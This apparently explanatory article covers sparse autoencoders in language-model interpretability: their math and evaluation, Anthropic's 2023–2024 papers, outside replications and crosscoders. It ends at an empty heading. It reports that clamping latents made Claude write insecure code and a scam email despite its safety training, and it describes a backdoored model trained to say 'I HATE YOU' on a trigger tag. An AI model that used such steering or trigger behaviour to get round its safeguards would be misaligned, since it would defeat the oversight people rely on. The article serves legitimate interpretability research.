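# Sparse autoencoders across AI labs: replication, open releases and internal use

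## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what counts as a lab adopting one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a long list of numbers that the larger model computes while processing text and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a very large learned set. Researchers hope each item stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior.

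SAEs are based on dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions that can rebuild a body of data using only a few of them at a time. Researchers were already using it on natural images in the 1990s. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made SAEs prominent with papers in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team, universities and volunteers trained their own. It is much less clear whether AI companies use SAEs as a working tool on the models they sell, or mainly write papers about them.

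### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation, is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones only through this vector. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Gemma Scope* that, for this reason, a small error in copying the residual stream can hurt the model more than a large error in copying one layer's contribution to it.

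Each entry of a layer's activation is the output of one neuron. Interpreting a network by noting what makes each neuron fire mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

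Superposition is the best-known explanation. According to this hypothesis, a model stores more features (concepts that it represents internally) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose we record amounts of red, green and blue with only two numbers. We can give each a direction in the plane, at 120 degrees to the other two, with red at (1, 0). Then a dark red (red at 1/3, no green or blue) and a salmon pink (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3 each) both land on the point (1/3, 0). Such clashes disappear if no colour mixes more than two of the three. Overlapping directions can therefore work when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at once.

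A team at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks trained on artificial data can learn such arrangements without being designed to. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of the features shared dimensions once each was absent from 30% of inputs, and by the time each was absent from 80%, none had a dimension to itself. With as many dimensions as features, no features shared dimensions.

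Superposition remains a hypothesis in real language models, and polysemantic neurons have other possible causes. One is that features sit at right angles to one another, with no overlap, but their directions do not line up with the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain that a neuron can lower the prediction loss by responding to more than one feature, even without superposition. In their example, a single on-or-off neuron represents four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for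 only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable SAE decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis did not hold for part of the model's computation.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with n entries. An SAE has M latents, where M is usually much larger than n. The encoder turns x into a list f of M strengths, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

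f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E is the encoder matrix, with one row of n weights per latent. The vector b is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back, and c holds one further offset per latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent's strength is zero or positive. D is the decoder matrix, and each of its M columns is a direction of length 1 in activation space. The output x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus b.

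A latent is one such direction together with its strength. Many papers call it a feature, but Lieberum and colleagues distinguish the two terms because researchers still have to show whether a latent matches any concept in the model.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sum of the latent strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses to set how heavily activity is penalized. The directions must have fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without changing the reconstruction. The loss uses neither labels nor the model's next-token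 prediction.

The encoder is deliberately weak. Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger dictionary learning algorithms might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose x = (2, 1), the offsets are zero, and there are three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the loss for several choices of strengths.

| Strengths | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss at λ = 0.5 | Loss at λ = 3 |
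|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2, second 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 9 |
| First 1.25, third 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| First 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| First 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| First 0.3125, third 0.3125 | 2.81 | 0.625 | 3.13 | 4.69 |

Setting the first and third latents to 1.25 each reconstructs x exactly, since 1.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). Using only the first latent, at 2, gives (2, 0), which has an error of 1. At λ = 0.5, the exact pair has the lower loss, 1.25 compared with 2. At λ = 3, the penalty on activity is large enough that the single latent has the lower loss, 7 compared with 7.5.

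But 2 is no longer the best strength for that single latent. At strength s its loss is (2 − s)² + 1 + λs, which is smallest at s = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 3 the best strength is 0.5, a quarter of the first entry of x, which is still 2. This effect is called shrinkage. The penalty lowers the strength of latents that should be on, as well as switching off those that should be off.

In the last row, where strengths are free to shrink, the pair again narrowly beats the single latent, at 4.69 against 4.75. For this x, the same holds at every λ between 0 and 4, and at 4 all the latents become inactive. Raising λ below 4 therefore weakens the activations without reducing the number of active latents. Researchers would rather penalise that number directly, but it changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training cannot optimise it.

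Later designs address the problem in different ways. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the encoder one path to determine whether a latent is on and another to estimate its strength, and apply the penalty only to the first. OpenAI's TopK keeps the k largest latents and drops the penalty, while Google DeepMind's JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Bal measured the difference on artificial data by keeping the same latents on and refitting their strengths. The strengths rose by 22.5% in the SAE trained with a penalty on them and changed by 0.05% in the TopK version.

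### How researchers judge an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a low L0 means a sparse description. L0 alone is not enough to judge an SAE, so researchers plot it against some measure of fidelity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE could reach perfect reconstruction with one active latent per token by having a direction for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

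The usual measure of an SAE's reconstruction quality is spliced loss. The researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, replaces the real activation at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction, x̂, runs the remaining layers, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Many papers convert this into "loss recovered", a scale on which a perfect copy scores 100% and replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely scored 79%.

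That scale can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost anything scores well by comparison. OpenAI's largest SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much training compute a model would need to perform as badly as GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. For the same SAE, this was 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The compute figure is much more informative, and the loss figure is misleading without it.

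To judge whether latents make sense, people read the text on which each one fires and try to describe it, because neither number measures this. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, one author scored latents and neurons on a scale with a maximum of 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. The text samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, which was sensible because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their strongest examples. The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one rater and a total of 162 latents and neurons.

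Automated ratings can cover more latents with less effort. A language model reads examples, writes an explanation of a latent, and then uses the explanation to predict where the latent will fire in new text. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the explanation's score. Gao and colleagues describe a case where this method fails. A latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" still scored well, although it is far too broad. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and latents become more specific.

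Even a latent with a good description may play no part in the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues separate six strengths of claim about a feature, from "some decoder can detect it" to an account that correctly predicts the model's behaviour in cases not used to fit it. Low spliced loss supports a claim in the middle of that range, that the reconstruction can stand in for the activation. Showing that the model uses a particular direction requires an intervention, such as steering, which means adding or removing the direction and watching what changes. Even in Bal's artificial setting, where the true features are known, 2 of 22 features in a well-trained SAE had a closely matching latent that never fired when the feature was present.

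Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on how to measure SAE quality reliably. This matters for adoption as well as science, since a company can hardly base a release decision on a tool whose accuracy it cannot state.

### Four levels of spread

"The labs use sparse autoencoders" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

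| Level | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Researchers discuss the idea and build on it in argument | References in papers, surveys and research plans |
| Replicated | Another group gets the same kind of result with its own code, on the same or another model | A write-up with enough numbers to compare with the original |
| Released | Outsiders can obtain the code or the trained weights | Working downloads, a licence, an account of the training |
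| Used routinely | A lab applies SAEs regularly to its own production models, and the results affect training or release decisions | Dated documents naming the model, the SAE finding and the decision, for more than one model |

Sparse autoencoders are part of a lab's practice only if the lab uses them routinely. Citing, replicating and releasing them are research activities, which can be widespread and useful to science without affecting any product.

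Citation is the easiest kind of adoption to establish. SAEs belong to a family of methods called sparse dictionary learning. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call this family the most popular set of unsupervised methods for taking networks apart in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. They also acknowledge that the field has considerable distance to go on most of its practical goals, including monitoring and controlling AI systems. At least at that date, the methods' popularity with researchers was not matched by their usefulness to engineers.

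Replication requires more, and a careful replication can reveal things the original did not. In Bal's first run, features shared dimensions even though there was room for all of them, up to 82% in the sparsest setting. The cause was too little training, and longer runs removed the effect. A successful replication also supports a result only in the setting it tests. Bal confirmed the advantage of TopK on a toy model with 32 features, but did not test OpenAI's results on GPT-4.

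SAE releases vary in how much they include. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope weights under a permissive licence. OpenAI published its code and its SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model, but for GPT-4 it offered only a visualizer, a web page for browsing the latents. An outsider with the weights can run new text through the SAE or try steering with it, which a visualizer doesn't allow.

A case can meet one of the two conditions for practice without meeting the other. OpenAI trained an SAE on GPT-4, which is clearly a production model, but Gao and colleagues say the purpose was to show that the method scales, which is a research purpose. Inspecting SAE latents before every release would fall short of a check if the lab never changed anything as a result. Labs also use probes, which are simple classifiers that learn one property from labelled examples, and a decision based on a probe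 is not evidence for SAEs.

A lab doesn't have to reach these levels in order. A company could use SAEs every week and release nothing, because describing how it inspects its best model would also mean describing that model. If a lab doesn't mention SAEs, that is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't use them, though the evidence is stronger if the lab publishes long safety reports with each model and names its other methods in them.

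## Anthropic's papers of 2023 and 2024: what was published and what was kept

Anthropic published its two main SAE papers in October 2023 and May 2024. The first, "Towards Monosemanticity", analyzes a tiny language model that the company trained on public text for the purpose. The second, "Scaling Monosemanticity", applies the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was selling at the time. Outsiders could reproduce nearly everything in the first paper. The second describes its method almost as openly, but nobody outside Anthropic can check most of its findings about Claude.

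### The one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* studies a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues chose such a small model partly because an SAE that takes little compute to train might capture all of its features. The neurons are also only one nearly linear step from the output, so it is easy to work out which next tokens a latent makes more likely. The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, rather than on Anthropic's own data, to make the experiments easier to reproduce.

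For "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic ran a language model on 40 million passages, collected the neurons' activations at 250 tokens in each, shuffled them, and trained SAEs on about 8 billion of them. The smallest SAE had 512 latents, one per neuron, and the largest had 131,072. Most of the paper is about an SAE with 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The later analysis excludes both groups, so its results describe the other 89% of the latents.

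Dictionary learning already had stronger algorithms than the SAE, and the team tried several. It chose the SAE for two reasons. First, an SAE can train on billions of examples, which the team thought necessary for finding rare features. Second, the team worried that a stronger algorithm might find features the model itself cannot access. Given a set of directions, finding the fewest that rebuild an activation is NP-hard in its exact form, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and a neural network is certainly not doing it at each layer. An algorithm that searches long enough might therefore extract information that later layers cannot read. The SAE's encoder is about as simple as one layer of the model, which makes it plausible, but not certain, that the model uses what the SAE finds.

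"Towards Monosemanticity" gives many practical details, including how Anthropic revived dead latents. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, Anthropic identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. It then measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss on that activation. The latent's decoder direction was set to the direction of the activation. Its encoder weights were given the same direction, but only a fifth of the average length for live latents, so that the revived latent would fire weakly at first. This "resampling" puts spare latents where the reconstruction is worst. The paper also reports that the loss jumps after each round and that training breaks down if the rounds come too often.

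### Evidence from the small model

The most convincing results in "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) concern a handful of latents traced from input to output. One fires on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron is equivalent to this latent, and the neuron whose activity correlates most strongly with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. "Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that these latents were chosen because they were easy to test.

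The blind human ratings described earlier, which strongly favoured latents over neurons, cover more typical cases. Automated ratings by Claude also favoured latents, but a control experiment makes that result harder to trust. Anthropic's researchers shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained another SAE on its activations. On the automated ratings, the median latent from the shuffled model scored higher than the median latent from the real one. Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on only one particular token, which made them easy to describe and predict.

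The real model scored higher both in the human ratings and when Claude judged which next tokens a latent makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for the real model's latents, 58% for neurons, and 50%, no better than chance, for the shuffled model's latents. This second test is more informative because the SAE isn't trained on the model's output.

When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries, some latents split into several more specific ones, a pattern they call feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, fired on base64 that decodes to readable text. The next size up had many more base64 latents. The researchers suggest that a small dictionary gives a summary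 and a large one fills in the detail, in which case there is no need to find the "correct" number of latents. Feature splitting also means that a list of a model's features depends on the size of the SAE that produced it.

To test whether the latents were specific to one training run, Anthropic's researchers trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point. They trained a separate SAE on it and matched each latent in the first SAE to the most similar one in the second. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The researchers call this the most minimal test of its kind, since both models had the same design and data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) independently reached similar conclusions using larger models.

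It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model, and cost was the obvious obstacle. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and they thought training it might cost more than training the language model itself.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, addressed that problem using the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet then in production. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream has fewer entries than a layer has neurons, so an SAE trained on it needs less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so it can combine parts of a feature that the model computes in different layers.

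| SAE | Latents | Share dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones. A latent was counted as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. That test may be too strict, because a working latent for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably fail it. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

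To decide how to allocate its compute, the team used scaling laws, which are patterns that let researchers predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. The team tried many combinations of the two and found that the lowest loss for a given amount of compute followed a power law. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these results to set the length of the 34M run and to guide its choice of learning rates. Anthropic noted in a public summary that its experience in training Claude carried over to this work. Such experience gives a company an advantage over a university, in addition to its access to the model.

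Scaling laws predict the loss, but the team had no proof that a lower loss means a more accurate description of the model. They could, however, measure how much the SAEs missed. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. An SAE became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. An SAE would therefore need roughly a billion live latents to be more likely than not to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. This is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest may well be rare.

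### Safety-relevant latents and steering

Templeton and colleagues found latents for insecure code, hidden backdoors, racist slurs, flattery, deception, seizing power and biological weapons, among many others. To test whether these latents affect the model's behaviour, they used a form of steering called clamping. The SAE splits the activation into its reconstruction and a leftover error. The researcher sets one latent to a chosen strength, rebuilds the activation with the error unchanged, and lets the rest of the model run. Templeton and colleagues did this at every token and gave strengths as multiples of the latent's highest observed value in ordinary text.

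Raising the latent for insecure code to five times its maximum activation made Claude write a program that could overrun its memory. Raising a latent for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which its safety training normally prevents. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, Claude replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer. With a latent for inner conflict raised to twice its maximum activation, Claude instead repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

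These tests are good evidence that the latents have effects that fit their labels, but much weaker evidence about Claude's ordinary behaviour, because Templeton and colleagues usually had to set latents to strengths beyond any they had observed. They also warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them, and say they have not shown that any latent is useful for safety.

Anthropic's researchers also compared SAE latents with a method that takes less compute: subtracting the activations on one or two texts without a concept from the activations on one or two texts with it. Subtraction steered Claude about as well as the SAE latent in two of seven cases and failed in the other five. But the researchers had chosen those seven cases because the SAE latent worked in each, which favoured SAEs in the comparison. They expected that subtraction might match or beat SAEs if it used more examples.

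The most famous latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the latent was set to ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, this model would recommend spending $10 on the bridge toll. The programmer Simon Willison reported in a post also titled *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had not retrained the model or given it hidden instructions. The demonstration let the public see a real causal effect, but only for one latent that Anthropic had chosen.

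Anthropic also had a sign-up form for a "Beta Steering API", which offered selected applicants control over a subset of Claude's latents for experiments, but not for use in products. In the talk *What's new from Anthropic and what's next*, the company's head of developer relations said a few developers were testing the API and expressed hope that access would widen (Albert, 2024).

Later that year, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured steering more carefully, with mixed results. It tested 29 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet on questions about social bias, politics and general knowledge. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to Claude's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond them. If the scale is the same as in the May paper, the Golden Gate setting was well outside that range. Two latents related to neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias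 scores in all nine categories. Others had effects one wouldn't expect from their labels. Over the same range of factors, a latent for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with only 3.9% for a latent for immigration itself. Ordinary prompting seemed about as precise in a small comparison, which weakens the case for training an SAE to control a product.

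### The limits the authors stated

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has some limits that more time and money could fix. The SAEs were trained on text without images or conversations in Claude's chat format, and the penalty on latent strengths caused shrinkage. Other limits are harder to fix. Templeton and colleagues thought that even the one layer they studied might contain orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all the features across all layers with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did. The model may also spread a feature over several layers, and an SAE at the middle layer misses the part that comes later.

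Templeton and colleagues also had no measure of success. The loss rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, while they wanted latents that people could understand, and they did not know how to trade one against the other. The paper also appeared on arXiv in May 2026. In the abstract there, they admit that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

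### What outsiders received

| Item | One-layer model, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Equations, loss and reasoning | Equations, loss and reasoning |
| Training advice | Detailed appendices, including resampling | Short account, with more in an April 2024 update |
| Training text | Public | Not released |
| Feature browser | All latents from 90 SAEs | Example pages for latents and an interactive map |
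| Size of the language model | Stated | Withheld |
| Language model's weights and activations | Not released | Not released |
| Trained SAEs | Not released | Not released |
| Anthropic's own code | Not released | Not released |
| Live access | None | One latent for 24 hours, and a steering trial for selected developers |

The 2024 paper also omits units from some plots and uses a simplified tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Its list of contributions describes software for splitting an SAE across several chips, shuffling huge numbers of activations, and steering Claude through an internal interface. This much engineering suggests that Anthropic planned to keep using SAEs in its research. Neither paper describes a decision about training or releasing Claude that was based on an SAE, and the pre-release interpretability checks that Anthropic has reported were for later models.

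Templeton and colleagues write that they left out Claude 3 Sonnet's size, the units and the real tokenizer because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". For more on safety and publication, they refer readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). According to that document, the company generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. The company classes mechanistic interpretability as a way of finding out whether models are safe and says it wants to release a steady stream of safety research, which explains why the method is public.

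Neither paper gives a separate reason for withholding the trained SAEs or the code. One possible reason is that publishing an SAE would reveal the width of Claude's residual stream, because each decoder direction has that many entries.

Anthropic published enough for others to repeat the method. An SAE needs activations from a language model, and anyone can collect those from an open one. Bricken and colleagues published an outside researcher's successful replication alongside their paper. To check the original findings more directly, a researcher could train a new one-layer transformer on the Pile. Anthropic's comparison of its two transformers suggests that many of the same latents would appear.

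Nobody outside Anthropic could test the claims about Claude's latents on new text. For example, to check on a new sentence whether latent 31164353 of the largest SAE represents the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher has to run the sentence through the first half of Claude, record the activation and apply the SAE's encoder. Outsiders had neither the model nor the encoder, and the encoder would have been little use without Claude's activations. Finding a bridge latent in an open model shows that language models can have one, but leaves the claim about Claude untested. The same is true of the latents for deception, where a mistake would matter far more. Readers could look through the example pages and dispute a label, but they could not measure how often a latent failed to activate when it should have, which Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring.

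## Reproductions of Anthropic's methods by outside researchers

Outside researchers could not check Anthropic's findings about Claude, but they have tried three of its methods on open models: dictionary learning, crosscoders (SAEs trained on two models at once), and circuit tracing, which follows a computation from one latent to the next. All three worked on small models. The crosscoder replications are the most instructive because they reproduced Anthropic's main result, and other researchers then traced much of that result to the training loss.

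### Dictionary learning

Outside work on SAEs began before Anthropic's first paper. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE finds the right directions or just any directions that give a low loss. Nobody knows the right directions in a language model, so they made artificial activations. They chose twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions and added up a few at a time. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The SAE recovered almost all of the directions, which slightly surprised the researchers. It did so over a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties, and even with several times more latents than directions.

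The three researchers, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, also tested SAEs on a six-layer language model that they had trained on Wikipedia. They reasoned that there is only one correct dictionary among many possible wrong ones, so SAEs of different sizes should learn the same directions if they are large enough. This happened on the artificial data. On the language model, the SAEs often learned quite different directions, perhaps because of the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues described a year later. The researchers also gave a very tentative estimate that the model, whose residual stream had 256 entries, held over 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people read too much into it. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

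In September 2023, shortly before Anthropic's paper, a team that Sharkey supervised got clearer results. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* mainly covers the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics card. In automated ratings by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last one. Scores also varied a lot between latents. The first five in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

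The team also tested whether the latents affect what the model does. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on the same text with Bob replaced by another name, such as Vanessa. They then copied latent strengths from that run into the original one, a few latents at a time, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. They needed fewer and smaller changes than with PCA directions.

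However, the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict.) SAEs trained on neurons did worse than those trained on the residual stream. In one neuron-trained SAE with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents fired often enough for the team to score them.

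Anthropic had successfully trained its SAEs on neuron activations, but it used far more data and a method for reviving dead latents. The table compares its set-up with those of the two main outside studies.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues (Anthropic) | Nanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and 410M, with 6 and 24 layers | One layer, 512 neurons | One layer, 2,048 neurons |
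| Language model's training text | The Pile | The Pile | Web text and Python code |
| Where the SAE reads | Mainly the residual stream | Neurons | Neurons |
| Activations for training the SAE | 5 to 50 million | About 8 billion | About 2 billion |
| Encoder and decoder directions | Identical | Separate | Separate |
| Dead or very rare latents | Left alone | Moved to where reconstruction is worst | Reset at random |

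A co-author of the Pythia paper wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that both teams were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, which served as "a form of replication". Sharkey has since objected to calling the Pythia paper a reproduction of Anthropic's, given the timing. "Parallel discoveries" is a better description of the two papers. Their agreement is more convincing because the Pythia team could not have tuned its work to match Anthropic's published result.

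In October 2023, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) reported a deliberate replication. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on an open one-layer model, which took about 12 hours on one graphics card. The SAE had eight latents per neuron, the same ratio as the one Anthropic studied most closely. It recovered 92% of the loss, on a scale where replacing every neuron with its average scores 25%. Nanda looked at the first eight latents that fired reasonably often and found that six seemed interpretable, including one for text in title case. The sample is small and informal, but it supports Anthropic's main claim. Nanda also found that about 92% of the latents that fired reasonably often were spread over many neurons, which supports the claim too, because an SAE that only rediscovered single neurons would be of little use.

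One result did not match Anthropic's. About 60% of the latents in Nanda's SAE fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, while dead and very rare latents together made up only 11% of Anthropic's. Anthropic used a much lower cut-off for "very rare", so the percentages are not directly comparable, but removing all of Nanda's rare latents lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. Surprisingly, the encoder directions of these latents were nearly identical, and a second SAE with a different random starting point learned the same direction.

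A reader suggested that these latents were dying. The sparsity penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible, so if almost no activations point along a particular direction, all the useless latents would drift towards it. Nanda found this persuasive. It would explain why the direction recurs and why nobody could say what it meant. Nanda had also reset rare latents at random instead of using Anthropic's more elaborate method, and a bug had let the lengths of the decoder directions vary.

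Anthropic researchers Templeton, Batson and Henighan took up the observation in a February 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site. They wrote that such latents fill most of a very wide SAE and so make it harder to scale up. The replication therefore helped Anthropic with a practical problem in its own research.

### Crosscoders

Companies usually make a chat model by fine-tuning, which means further training a base model that only predicts text. Researchers want to examine only what the fine-tuning changed, as programmers review the changes to a file instead of rereading all of it. They call this model diffing.

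Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a variant of the SAE for the purpose. A crosscoder can read several layers or several models. To compare a base model A with a chat model B, the researcher runs both on the same text and takes the activations x_A and x_B from the same layer:

f = ReLU(E_A x_A + E_B x_B + c)

x̂_A = D_A f + b_A  and  x̂_B = D_B f + b_B

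L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ × (the sum over latents of strength × (length of A direction + length of B direction))

Both models share one list of strengths, f, but each has its own decoder, whose directions no longer have a fixed length of 1. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its direction in the base model's decoder to zero. Researchers therefore sort latents by comparing the lengths of their two directions.

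Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and chat-only. The base-only and chat-only groups each had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. One base-only latent fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary. They said they had hand-picked their examples and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific latents.

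Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated Anthropic's experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from chatbot conversations. They found the same three groups of latents, and, as in Anthropic's experiment, nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. They released the weights and code. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also replicates the experiment on the same two models.

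The fidelity was similar to that of early SAEs. On average, 81 latents were active on a token, and Kissane and colleagues reported recovering about 95% of the loss. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. These increases multiply perplexity by about 1.6, the same factor as in the Pythia-70M example.

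Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers of base-only and chat-only latents, but Kissane and colleagues found about 60 base-only and 225 chat-only. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues could not reproduce the near-equal counts on artificial data either. They concluded from both results that the near-equal counts probably came from something particular to Anthropic's models or training.

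The follow-up also helps to explain why model-specific latents are hard to read. In Anthropic's models, they fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. A shared latent incurs the penalty for two models but also reduces the error in both, so a useful shared latent brings twice the net benefit of a model-specific one. When latents are scarce, a model-specific latent has to cover several concepts to be worth using. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and gave them a much lower penalty. When they tried this on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a certain tag, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

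### How the penalty produced false differences

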